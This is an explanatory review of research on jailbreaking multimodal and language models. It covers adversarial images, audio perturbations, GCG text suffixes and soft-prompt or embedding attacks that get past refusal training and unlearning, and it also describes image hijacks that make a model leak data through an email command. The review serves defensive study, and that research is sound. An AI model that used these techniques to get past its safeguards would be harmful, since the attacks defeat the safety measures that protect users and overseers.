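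The gap between text and image attacks was smaller in a larger automatic test. Qi and colleagues prompted MiniGPT-4 with 1,225 text openings known to draw toxic continuations, then used classifiers to score what it wrote. One classifier rated 34.8 per cent of continuations toxic with an ordinary picture, 53.6 per cent with the smallest-budget picture, 54.8 per cent with the tuned tokens and 66.0 per cent with the unlimited picture. The tokens did about as well as the smallest-budget picture despite their higher loss, so a lower loss on 66 sentences is only a rough guide to how a model will behave with other requests.

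The team also ran the image attack, but not the text attack, on two other models. Toxic continuations rose from 34.2% to 61.3% on InstructBLIP, which also uses Vicuna, and from 9.2% to 52.3% on a version of LLaVA that uses Llama-2-Chat, which had more extensive safety training. The LLaVA result is more persuasive because that model rarely produced toxic text before the attack.

Qi and colleagues cautioned that no theory guarantees that models are easier to attack through images than through text, and that better methods for searching over tokens might narrow the gap.

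### How much the 2023 results can support

The biggest problem with this comparison is that the text attacks were weak. Qi and colleagues used AutoPrompt, an older method that did far worse than GCG in Zou and colleagues' tests. The attack in the bottom row of the table would probably look stronger with GCG, but these experiments can't show by how much. The 8 per cent that Carlini and colleagues reported for Vicuna also came from a weak text attack, as their own brute-force tests had indicated.

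Loose scoring can't account for the difference between 8 and 100 per cent, because Carlini and colleagues looked for the target phrase in both their text and image experiments. It does limit what the 100 per cent means, because making a model produce a chosen toxic phrase is much easier than making it give detailed and correct help with a crime. The team noted that their attacked model gave poor advice on a serious crime.

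The models were also small, and their developers had added image inputs with little or no safety training on images. The results might be different for a large model trained to refuse harmful requests accompanied by images.

Later work supports the finding that pictures are easy to search. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) attacked MiniGPT-4 without computing gradients. Its method changes the whole picture at random and estimates which way to move from how the loss responds. With no limit on how much the picture could change, it succeeded on 80, 90, 80 and 60 per cent of requests in the four categories, within four percentage points of the results Qi and colleagues had obtained with gradients. The search took 29.5 hours. The loss evidently varies smoothly enough with the picture for random changes to reveal a useful direction,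 so the attacker's advantage doesn't depend entirely on having the gradient.

### Later comparisons of text and images

The most informative comparison with GCG is in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* by Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024). They attacked Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that converts images into discrete tokens. Gradients can't pass through this conversion, so the team trained a small network to approximate it with a continuous function and sent the image through that network instead.

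With the substitute in place, images each tuned for a single request succeeded on 70 or 71 per cent of 80 requests, depending on the substitute's design. GCG succeeded on 64 per cent. The difference is five or six requests, which could easily be chance. GCG also ran for 200 steps, while the image search ran for 500.

The team also tuned single inputs on ten requests and tested them on 80 others. The difference was larger here. The best picture succeeded on 72.5 per cent and the best suffix on 50 per cent.

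The difference in computation was clearer. Rando and colleagues estimate that a successful image took somewhat more than a third of the computation of a successful suffix, even though the image filled 1,024 input positions and the suffix filled 20. Their estimate counts only the tuned positions. GCG also has to reprocess the request and the target reply for each of the 512 prompts it tries per step, so the true difference was probably larger.

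The images no longer outperformed the text attack, GCG, once the model's own conversion was restored. Images made with one design of the substitute then succeeded on 47.5 per cent of requests and those made with the other on none, compared with 64 per cent for GCG. GCG also did slightly better against a version of the model with Circuit Breakers, a defence that retrains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful content. GCG succeeded on 10 per cent of requests there, and images on at most 3.8 per cent, even with the continuous substitute in place and although the defence had been trained only on text.

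No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared text and image attacks on the same current vision-language model with equal computation and full access to the model. The closest studies lack part of what a fair comparison needs.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Align is not Enough*, ran the text attack GCG and Qi and colleagues' image attack with full access to two small models, LLaVA-7B and MiniGPT-v2-7B, mainly to study the attacks in combination. A tuned picture together with a tuned suffix succeeded more often than either alone, as judged by GPT-4. They also point out that adding a picture allows a shorter suffix, which is harder for a filter to detect. A real attacker may not need to choose between text and images, since many models accept both in the same message.

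*FORCE* (2025) compared text and image attacks on five models, but took its GCG suffixes from a separate text-only model, Mistral-7B, so the comparison can't show what either kind of attack would achieve with full access to the target. Its own image method did better than GCG on InstructBLIP (92 against 53 per cent), Idefics3 (64 against 34) and Qwen2.5-VL (11 against 5). GCG did better on Llama 3.2 Vision (13 against 2) and on a version of LLaVA (74 against 69) that uses Mistral as its language model, which gave the text suffixes an advantage.

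Neither text nor image attacks succeeded more than 13 per cent of the time on Qwen2.5-VL or Llama 3.2 Vision. These models may resist attacks better than older ones, or suffixes and images tuned on other models may not transfer to them.

### Sound

Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) tested in *SpeechGuard* whether the same approach works on recordings, which are also continuous. They built four speech models at Amazon by connecting an audio encoder to language models of three and seven billion parameters, and trained them to refuse harmful requests. Fifteen people recorded 180 harmful questions, and the attacker altered each recording to make the model begin its answer by agreeing.

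The attack succeeded on 93 to 97 per cent of the recordings that each model had handled safely before. An answer counted as a success only if another language model, Claude 2.1, judged it unsafe and relevant to the question, a stricter standard than looking for a phrase. Random noise succeeded at most 7.3 per cent of the time, even with several attempts per recording, so unfamiliar sound alone doesn't explain the failures.

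The altered recordings were hard to tell from the originals. On average, the added signal had less than a millionth of the speech's energy. The search was also quick, with 80 per cent of the successful attacks on the seven-billion-parameter models needing fewer than 20 steps.

Peri and colleagues did not compare this with a text attack on the same models. Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, compared text and audio attacks on four public models and found the text attack more effective. They typed the harmful request and used either GCG to tune a text suffix or PGD to tune a separate sound clip, such as part of an audiobook, a telephone conversation or a piece of music. They tuned each suffix or clip on eight requests for 1,000 steps and tested it on 480 others.

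A 16-token suffix succeeded on 59 per cent of requests to Qwen2.5 Omni and 91 per cent of requests to Qwen2 Audio. Google's Gemma 3N was much harder to attack, and even a suffix four times as long succeeded on only 3 per cent of requests. Attacks through sound alone were consistently weaker than attacks through text. They worked best when they started from music, and longer clips generally worked better than short ones.

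This result counts against any claim that continuous inputs are always easier to attack. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the speech encoder dampens small changes. They also let each value in the waveform change by at most 0.001, but that limit is probably not the main reason their results differ from those in *SpeechGuard*. If both teams scaled their recordings in the same way, the search settings in *SpeechGuard* couldn't have moved any value further than that either.

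The difference in tasks seems a more likely reason. Peri and colleagues tuned each recording for the one question spoken in it, while Krishnan and colleagues needed a single clip to work with hundreds of typed requests. The text attack also had an advantage in the later study, because GCG tried 32 new suffixes at every step and PGD made only one update to the sound. The models also differed, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

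When Krishnan and colleagues tuned a text suffix and an audio clip together, the combination succeeded more often than either alone. With music, the combination also worked on Gemma 3N, which had largely resisted both separately. Tuning the suffix first and the audio afterwards took between a quarter and a sixth as long as tuning them together, but the success rate fell by about ten points on average.

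Krishnan and colleagues' work also shows that a continuous input doesn't always come with a usable gradient. Many speech models first convert the waveform with software that doesn't pass gradients back. The researchers chose models where they could fix this and rewrote parts of the software. An attacker with the weights can do the same, so the obstacle delays an attack but gives little lasting protection.

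Tests on encoders alone fit the view that sound behaves more like an image than like text. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) found that attacks through sound were about as effective as attacks through images, while text attacks were weaker. However, its models match and classify inputs rather than answer requests, and the text attack could change only 10 per cent of the tokens.

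### Adding noise to the tuned input

Inputs that an attacker can find in a few steps can also be fragile. Peri and colleagues added faint random noise to their altered recordings before the model received them. This cut the attack's success rate from above 90 per cent to 8 per cent or less on every model, with little effect on the models' usefulness.

Qi and colleagues tried a similar defence on pictures, called DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to clean it. Under the unlimited attack, DiffPure cut the rate of toxic continuations from 66 per cent to between 31 and 34 per cent, about the same as with no attack. It worked less well on the picture that the attack was allowed to change least, where the rate stayed between 37 and 50 per cent.

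These attackers had not planned for the noise. When Peri and colleagues told the attacker about their defence, the attack could get past it again, though it succeeded less often and needed a more audible change.

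## Is an adversarial image the same thing as a soft prompt?

In most vision-language models, an adversarial image is a kind of soft prompt, because it reaches the language model as a sequence of vectors that match no tokens. The attacker can use only vectors that the encoder and projector produce from some picture, whereas a soft prompt tuned directly can contain any vectors. This restriction rules out nearly all soft prompts, but many image attacks still succeed.

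### Prompt tuning

Soft prompts began as a way to adapt a model to a task by training few parameters. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze the weights of Google's T5 language models, placed extra vectors in front of the embedded text, and trained only those vectors on examples of the task. They called this prompt tuning. The usual alternative, fine-tuning, changes the model's weights. The largest T5 has 11 billion weights, while a soft prompt of five vectors for it has 20,480 numbers.

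On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language understanding tests, prompt tuning did worse than fine-tuning on small models but matched it on the largest. The largest model did well even with a single tuned vector, and using more than 20 helped only slightly at any model size. One T5 model with a tuned prompt also beat GPT-3, which was more than 220 times larger and received its instructions and examples as ordinary text.

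An attacker can use the same procedure with different training examples. Qi and colleagues' attack on MiniGPT-4 was in effect prompt tuning through a picture, with 66 derogatory sentences as the training data.

### The same problem with and without an encoder

Let e be the sequence of vectors in the positions that an image normally fills, and let L(e) be the attack loss when the language model receives them. An attacker who controls the model's internals can solve

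minimise L(e) over all e.

An attacker who can only supply a picture x has to solve

minimise L(g(x)) over all permitted x,

where g stands for the encoder and projector together. The reachable set is the collection of all sequences g(x) that permitted pictures produce. Every sequence in it is also available to the first attacker, so the lowest loss with free vectors can't be higher than the lowest loss with images:

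min L(e) ≤ min L(g(x)).

The two searches also share most of their calculation. A small change δ to the pixels changes the vectors by about J·δ, where J is the Jacobian of g (its table of derivatives). The gradient for the pixels is therefore Jᵀ·∇L(e). Backpropagation first computes ∇L(e), the gradient that a soft-prompt attacker would use, then carries it back through the projector and encoder. This second step removes any part of the gradient that is perpendicular to every change in the vectors that small pixel changes can produce.

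This description doesn't fit every model. Qwen3-VL and LLaMA Adapter also feed image information into their inner layers, whereas a soft prompt sets vectors only at the input. An image given to these models is more like prefix-tuning (Li and Liang, *Prefix-Tuning*, 2021), which tunes free vectors at every layer. When Li and Liang tuned only the input embeddings, performance dropped significantly. Lester and colleagues later had more success tuning the input alone, possibly because Li and Liang's models were smaller than the largest T5.

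### How much of the space can an image reach?

The sizes of two common models show how restrictive the encoder and projector are.

| | MiniGPT-4 (13B) | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 | 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 |
| Embedding values | 32 × 5,120 = 163,840 | 576 × 4,096 = 2,359,296 |
| Fewest values at any stage | 32 × 768 = 24,576 | 338,688 |
| Largest possible dimension of the reachable set, as a share of the embedding space | 15% | 14% |

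In MiniGPT-4, all the information from the picture has to pass through the Q-Former's 32 vectors of 768 numbers, or 24,576 numbers in total. The linear layer after the Q-Former makes these vectors longer without adding any freedom. Comparing only the 150,528 pixel values with the 163,840 embedding values misses this limit and makes the model look almost unrestricted. In LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, the pixel input has fewer numbers than any later stage.

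A smooth map from fewer dimensions to more misses almost all of the larger space. To see why, take a box of possible inputs with d dimensions and cut it into small cubes, n along each side, which makes n^d cubes. A smooth map can stretch distances within the box by at most some fixed factor, so each cube lands in a region whose width is proportional to 1/n. In a space of D dimensions, the volume of such a region is proportional to 1/n^D. The total volume that the map can cover is therefore at most

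constant × n^d / n^D = constant / n^(D − d).

The cubes can be as small as one likes, so if D is larger than d, the covered volume must be zero, just as an infinitely thin thread takes up no space in a room. The chance that any image could exactly produce a randomly chosen soft prompt is therefore zero.

However, a set with zero volume can still come close to every point in a space, as a long enough thread, crumpled up, can in a room. The 15 and 14 per cent are only upper limits, since an encoder may barely respond to many kinds of change in a picture. A perturbation budget shrinks the reachable set further, to a small neighbourhood around the vectors of the original photograph.

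### Why an attacker may not need the rest

For most attackers, any soft prompt that brings the loss low enough will do. The loss changes continuously with the vectors, so if one sequence brings it below a given level, all sequences close enough to that one do too. Successful soft prompts therefore form regions with volume. The set of soft prompts that images can produce only has to pass through one of these regions, which it can easily do without filling the whole space.

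Counting the conditions also shows that an attacker generally cannot use an image to reproduce a given soft prompt in MiniGPT-4, because they would have to match 163,840 numbers by adjusting, in effect, at most 24,576. Getting the loss below a chosen level is a single condition, and only experiments can show whether images can meet it. Carlini and colleagues' perfect success rate on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA shows that they can when the goal is a short toxic phrase.

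### Making an image act like a sentence

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) tried to make an image that would have the same effect on a model as a typed instruction. The model was a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and the instruction was to answer as though the Eiffel Tower now stood in Rome.

Bailey and colleagues first tried to tune an image so that its vectors moved close to the embeddings of the typed instruction. In these informal tests, as in an earlier team's work, the vectors never got close enough to affect the answers much. Bailey's team attributes this to the modality gap, the tendency of image and text vectors to occupy separate regions.

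They then tried to match the instruction's effect instead of its embeddings. They ran the model with the typed instruction on 82,000 prompts, most of them ordinary requests, and recorded its next-token probabilities. Then they removed the instruction and tuned the picture until the model gave similar probabilities. Tuning the picture to match only the written answers would have captured little of the instruction's effect, because the instruction doesn't change the answer to most questions.

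With no limit on changes to the picture, the model answered 17 of 20 test questions as though the tower were in Rome. When asked which river runs beside the tower, it named the Tiber, so it had not just learned to repeat one sentence.

Bailey and colleagues also tuned three other kinds of picture. The first made the model reply to everything with the same fixed sentence. The second made it copy the user's message into a command to send an email, which could leak private information. The third made it comply with harmful requests. The table gives success rates in per cent.

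| Input | Fixed sentence | Email command | Harmful requests | Tower in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Altered picture, 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Altered picture, 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 76 | 0 |
| Altered picture, 16/255 | 99 | 90 | 92 | 10 |
| Altered picture, 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 90 | 40 |
| Altered picture, no limit | 100 | 100 | 64 | 85 |
| GCG suffix | 13.5 | 0 | 82 | not tested |
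| Typed instruction | not tested | not tested | not tested | 100 |

A budget of 16/255 was enough for the first three purposes but gave only two correct answers out of 20 for the last. Making the model answer as if the tower were in Rome is a harder task, since the right answer depends on the question. Changes to the photograph within this budget may be unable to produce the vectors needed, or the search may have failed to find them. Tuning unconstrained vectors on the same task would help show which explanation is right, but Bailey and colleagues report no such test.

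GCG scored low partly because the scoring was strict. In the first task, most replies to its suffixes contained the fixed sentence but counted as failures because extra tokens followed it. On harmful requests, which the team scored by hand, GCG came within 10 points of the best image. The suffix also probably had fewer positions than the image. Bailey and colleagues gave it 32 tokens, which they say is the number an image becomes in LLaVA, but their images appear to have been 224 by 224 pixels, which LLaVA would turn into 256 vectors.

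Removing the limit on the picture lowered compliance with harmful requests from 92 to 64 per cent. Bailey and colleagues suspect overfitting, because when the attack failed, the model tended to produce the opening that the tuning targeted without answering the request. The inequality above means that a larger choice of vectors permits a lower loss, but a lower loss doesn't always produce harmful answers more often.

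### Attacks with free vectors

An embedding-space attack skips the encoder and tunes the model's input vectors directly. The attacker has to run the model themselves, because companies that offer models online generally accept text and images but not raw vectors. Some researchers have proposed that these companies accept tuned prefixes from customers, which would remove this barrier.

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) added up to 20 free vectors after a harmful request and tuned them together, with no limit on their size. They tested the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard. When they tuned vectors separately for each request, every model eventually complied with every request, except for Vicuna under the single-vector attack, where it complied with 99.4 per cent. On average, a model began to agree after nine tuning steps.

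These cumulative rates count a request as a success if the model complied at any point in the search. On Llama 2, one setting gave 68.5 per cent when the team scored only the first answer that began with the target response, and 100 per cent when they counted every attempt. The team also scored answers by checking them against the usual list of refusal phrases.

A soft prompt can also work on requests it wasn't tuned on. Schwinn and colleagues tuned one on 130 requests and tested it on the remaining three-quarters of the dataset, where it succeeded on 93.6 per cent after 90 steps. Fine-tuning Llama 2 to remove its refusals succeeded on 88.8 per cent after 50 steps. The soft prompt reached that rate after 30 steps, using a quarter of the memory that fine-tuning needed. The team tried only one method of fine-tuning, so soft prompts may not work better in general. But the results show that someone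 with the weights can get around refusal training without changing them.

Schwinn and colleagues also used free vectors to look for information that developers had tried to remove from a model, a process called unlearning. Llama 2 correctly answered 34.5 per cent of the 55 questions they wrote about Harry Potter, and a version trained to forget the books answered 3.6 per cent. With the best attack, that version answered 30.9 per cent. The target responses didn't contain the answers, so the weights must still have held much of the information.

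However, the attack had many attempts at each question, while the original Llama 2 had one. On this test, sampling 100 answers to each question with no attack was nearly as effective as using tuned vectors, recovering 27.8 per cent. Using more vectors made the attack less successful, which Schwinn and colleagues attributed to overfitting, as Bailey and colleagues did with their unlimited picture.

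### Changing the request's own embeddings

An attacker can also leave the number of vectors unchanged and slightly move the embeddings of the request itself. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, with a penalty that keeps each vector near its starting point. The answers mostly stayed on topic, even though moving the embeddings could have garbled the request.

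They tested four models with three to seven billion parameters and counted an answer as harmful only if both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 classified it as harmful. The attack succeeded on 72 to 79 per cent of the requests in AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG, and on 38 to 50 per cent of those in HarmBench, a more varied set. In their tests, the 2024 method of adding free vectors succeeded on 18 to 49 per cent of AdvBench requests.

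This is far below the near-total success that Schwinn and colleagues reported, and much of the difference comes from scoring. On Llama 3.2, the added vectors succeeded on 83 per cent of AdvBench requests according to the phrase list but only 18 per cent according to the two judges. The phrase list can also undercount successes. Li and colleagues' own attack on Qwen3 scored 39 per cent by the phrase list and 73 per cent by the judges, because harmful answers often included a warning that matched the list.

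The comparison also favours the newer attack because it had up to four rounds per request, each aiming for a different response, while the older one had a single round. After its first round, the newer attack scored about 19 to 22 points lower on the phrase list than the older one on three of the four models, and about the same on the fourth. Li and colleagues don't give the judges' scores for that round, so it's unclear how much of the final advantage came from staying close to the request and how much from the extra rounds. An attacker restricted to a small neighbourhood in the embedding space still obtained harmful answers to most AdvBench requests.

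### What a soft prompt can't do

A free vector, which can take any value, can produce more different continuations than the tokens in a model's vocabulary. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, used each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, as the start of a text and got 24,426 different continuations. They found 46,812 by varying a single free vector in the same position, without searching exhaustively.

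They also proved a limit on what such vectors can change. The limit concerns attention, the step in which each position in the input gathers information from the others as a weighted average. The weights add up to one. If a tuned vector s joins the input and receives a share a of the weight, every other weight A shrinks to

A_new = (1 − a) · A.

Suppose a position gives three words 60, 30 and 10 per cent of its attention, and the tuned vector takes half. The words now get 30, 15 and 5 per cent, in the same proportions as before. If the output of the attention step used to be t, it becomes

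t_new = a · v + (1 − a) · t,

where v depends only on s. The tuned vector can pull the output in one fixed direction, but it can't make the model attend to a different word. With several tuned vectors, the pull can be any mixture of their directions.

Petrov and colleagues derived this for prefix-tuning, but it also applies to soft prompts in ordinary chatbots, where each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that a soft prompt at the start of such a model's input has the same effect as a matching set of vectors at every layer, because later text cannot influence the soft prompt. The proof fails for models in which positions attend in both directions.

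Petrov and colleagues illustrated the limit with a small model trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning could teach it to sort in descending order, but a tuned prefix could not, because the model kept attending to the smallest numbers first. They conclude that tuned vectors can bring out or combine skills a model already has but can't teach it a task that needs new patterns of attention. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, where they treat a prompt as evidence about which familiar task the model faces. They find that for some target tasks no prompt is optimal and only changing the weights helps.

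The limit holds strictly only where the rest of the input stays the same, as in the first layer. Later layers receive outputs that the tuned vectors have altered, so attention there can shift. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed attention in large language models, and that longer prefixes changed it more. Some of this effect follows from the formula, since a longer prefix takes a larger share of the attention weight.

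Other proofs seem to support the opposite conclusion. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) shows that tuned prefixes can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove a similar result for one attention layer with random weights. Their soft prompt works much like a stored table of examples. Attention compares the input with the entries and averages their values, weighting the nearest entries most.

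These results are compatible with the formula because different inputs can attend to different tuned vectors and so receive different pulls. This hardly happened in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, where the attention to each vector stayed nearly constant across inputs. Hsu and Lai's construction trades off the length of the prompt against the size of its vectors and the width of the model. An image has a fixed number of vectors, all of which must be outputs of the encoder, so neither proof shows what an image can do.

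These limits offer little protection against attacks on refusals. The attacker only has to bring back behaviour the model had before refusal training, and Petrov and colleagues' theory allows that kind of change. The limits matter more for what the attacker gets afterwards, because a soft prompt is a poor way to give a model knowledge or skills it never learned.

### Can a soft prompt be read back as text?

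Lester and colleagues tried to read their trained soft prompts by finding the tokens nearest to each vector. The five nearest tokens often had closely related meanings (for example, "entirely", "completely" and "totally"). Random vectors showed no such pattern. A prompt trained on questions that were often about science had many vectors near words such as "science" and "technology". But the nearest tokens didn't form readable instructions when read in order, and in long prompts several vectors often had the same neighbours.

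Translating an attack back into text can be misleading. When Li and colleagues replaced each altered embedding with the nearest token, they recovered the original request exactly, for every prompt and model. A filter for strange suffixes would not flag the recovered text, though a filter for harmful requests still could. Running the model on the recovered tokens instead of the altered vectors would remove the attack.

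## Why is there nearly always a successful input to find?

Two things could explain why inputs that make the model comply are so common. The first is that an image or a set of free vectors can carry far more information than an attacker needs to determine the model's reply. This explains well how an attacker can dictate long replies word for word. The second is that developers teach refusal with ordinary text and pictures, which leaves the model's behaviour on optimised inputs largely undetermined. This explains better than the first why refusals break so easily.

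### Counting the possible inputs

An image fills 32 positions in MiniGPT-4's input. In 2023, Qi and colleagues counted how many different images and texts could go there. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values with 256 settings each, which allows

256^150,528 ≈ 10^362,507

different pictures. Choosing 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000 allows 10^128 texts.

These counts limit an attacker's control over the reply. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write V^t different replies of t tokens, so an attacker who wants to be able to force any of them needs at least V^t different inputs. If V is 10,000, there are enough texts to assign a different one to each reply of up to 32 tokens, and enough pictures to do the same for replies of up to about 90,600 tokens.

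Real control is far below this ceiling because many different pictures have almost the same effect on the model. In MiniGPT-4, all the information from a picture passes through a bottleneck of 24,576 numbers. If the model stores each number in 16 bits, the bottleneck has about 10^118,370 possible states, so huge numbers of pictures must produce the same state.

Bailey and colleagues' results show that the number of allowed images can be a misleading guide to whether an attack will succeed. A budget of 2/255 leaves up to five settings per pixel value, or about 10^105,000 versions of one photograph. Their attack never made the model produce the fixed sentence within that budget, but it succeeded 94 per cent of the time at 4/255. Probably none of the images allowed by the smaller budget moved the model's internal vectors far enough.

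### Fort's scaling law

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measures how much of a model's output an attacker can control by changing its input vectors directly, without an image.

Each experiment started with a context of random tokens and a random target of t tokens. Fort let the attacker change the vectors of the first a tokens in the context, just after the embedding table, and tuned the changes for 300 steps. An attack succeeded only if the model's most probable continuation matched the whole target. For each a, Fort estimated t_max, the target length at which half the attacks succeeded. The results followed a straight line:

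t_max = κ · a.

The slope κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate with one input vector.

Fort derives κ by counting bits. If a vector has d numbers stored with p bits each, an attacker who controls a vectors has a·d·p bits to set. Picking one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits, so a target of t_max tokens takes t_max·log₂V bits. Suppose the attacker has to control χ bits of input for every bit of output. Then

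a · d · p = χ · t_max · log₂V,

and dividing by a·χ·log₂V gives

κ = d · p / (χ · log₂V).

Fort calls χ the attack resistance. A value of 1 would mean that each bit of input controlled one bit of output.

Take Pythia-1.4B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Its vectors have 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits, and its vocabulary of 50,304 tokens requires about 15.6 bits per token. With χ equal to 1, one vector could dictate about 2,100 tokens. Fort measured about 128, which gives

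χ = 32,768 / (128 × 15.6) ≈ 16.

The idea behind the law comes from image classification. A classifier might sort pictures with 150,528 values each into 1,000 classes, and specifying a class takes only about 10 bits. Fort hypothesizes that when the input has so many more dimensions than the output, the regions belonging to different classes lie close together almost everywhere, so a small change can reach any class. Researchers can test this on a language model by requiring the attack to produce longer and longer replies until it fails.

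### How well the law holds

The formula predicts that t_max grows in proportion to the number of vectors and that χ is about the same across models and kinds of attack. It can't predict κ for a new model by itself, because Fort calculates χ from the measured κ.

The evidence for proportional growth is strong. On Pythia-1.4B, Fort also varied the fraction f of each vector's numbers that the attacker could change and the number n of contexts that one change had to steer towards separate targets. The law then becomes t_max = κ·f·a/n, and results from 12 combinations fell along the predicted line.

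The evidence for a constant χ is weaker, as Fort's measurements show.

| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Output tokens per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
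| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Fort calls χ surprisingly constant, and within the Pythia family it stays between 15 and 25 while the number of parameters grows 40-fold. Vector width clearly affects the multiplier, but so does something else about the model. Pythia-2.8B has wider vectors than Pythia-1.4B but a lower multiplier. With the same χ as the smaller model, its multiplier would have been about 160. Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B all have vectors of the same width, yet their multipliers differ by up to a factor of three.

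### Swapping tokens

Fort then tested whether the same bit-counting works for text. On Pythia-70M, a program went through the opening tokens of a 40-token context one at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the best. It had to replace 11.7 tokens to force one chosen output token half the time, 16.7 to force two, and 33.4 to force four.

Dividing output tokens by replaced tokens gives ratios of 0.085, 0.12 and 0.12, with an unweighted average of 0.11. Fort reports a weighted average of about 0.12, which is possible only if the least certain estimates get the most weight.

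Choosing a token gives an attacker 15.6 bits, compared with 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits for a free vector in this model. If both attacks used their bits equally well, the multiplier for tokens would be

24.2 × 15.6 / 8,192 ≈ 0.046.

Fort's measured value is 2.6 times higher, as the paper's results table shows, although its introduction reports agreement within a factor of two. With the plain average, the difference is still a factor of 2.3. The prediction is nonetheless fairly good for such a simple theory. A free vector controlled about 200 times as much output as a swapped token, compared with a predicted ratio of about 520.

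The mismatch means that tokens give more control per bit than free vectors do. Fort suggests this is because the model was trained on real tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. The true mismatch may be larger, since the program chose tokens one at a time without revising them, and a better search might need fewer tokens.

The paper also mistakenly gives 2^2048 as the number of states of a vector of 512 16-bit numbers. Each number has 2^16 states, so the vector has (2^16)^512 = 2^8192. The error doesn't affect the prediction above, which uses the correct number of bits.

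These experiments are a long way from showing that Fort's law holds for attacks on chatbots. The models had at most 2.8 billion parameters and no refusal training, the targets were random tokens, and the attack could change the vectors without limit. Fort names vision-language models as a reason to worry about such attacks but didn't attack one.

Images often come before the user's question, so it matters whether an attack still works when other text separates the image from the reply. On Pythia-70M, putting up to 100 random tokens between the altered vector and the reply did not visibly weaken the attack. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector still controlled about eight tokens of the reply.

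### How much text fits in one vector?

Studies of text compression have since repeated much of Fort's experiment on newer models. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one free vector at the start of the input and tuned it until the frozen model could reproduce a chosen text. They counted a text as stored if the model predicted at least 99 per cent of its tokens correctly.

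| Model | Tokens stored, text from books | Tokens stored, random words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

The 139 tokens for Pythia-1.4B are close to Fort's 128, although the two teams defined success differently. Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have the same width, stored more than twice as many random words. In Fort's terms, χ is about 6 for Llama-3.2-1B and about 5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Newer models therefore seem to give an attacker more control per bit, perhaps because of better pretraining, which is how Kuratov and colleagues explain the difference between older and newer models.

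Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as Fort's law predicts. Sixteen vectors were enough for Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce 7,168 tokens. The effect isn't specific to transformers, the design behind most language models. Mamba, a non-transformer model, stored 512 tokens in one vector at 1.4 billion parameters.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that a model can meet the 99 per cent threshold and still fail to reproduce the text. The usual test gives the model the correct preceding tokens at every step, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. In one set of runs, Llama-3.2-1B predicted 99.0 per cent of tokens correctly under this test but only 0.2 per cent when it had to continue from its own output. Its mistakes in the usual test were almost all in the first two tokens, and when it continued from its own output,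 those early mistakes made the rest of the text diverge from the target.

Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthened the target one token at a time and required a perfect result before adding the next. By this stricter standard, one vector still held an average of 1,438 tokens of book text for Llama-3.1-8B and 430 for Pythia-1.4B. The Pythia figure is nearly three times the one in the table, for text from the same collection of books. Tarasov's team tuned the vector in much larger steps, which may explain the difference. On another model, SmolLM2-1.7B, changing only how the search represented the vector raised the average from 335 to 957 tokens. These figures are minimums that a better search might raise, as are Fort's, which came from only 300 steps.

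An attacker doesn't even need the model to read back its own output. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) filled the input with one tuned vector followed by many copies of a second, and the model produced the whole text in a single pass. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 724 tokens of natural text this way with 99 per cent accuracy.

### More than one solution

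For any given text, many different vectors work. When Kuratov and colleagues started searches from different random points, the searches usually ended at vectors far apart, and vectors on the straight line between two solutions produced errors. Mezentsev and Oseledets, using their own set-up, found that curved paths could join solutions without losing much accuracy.

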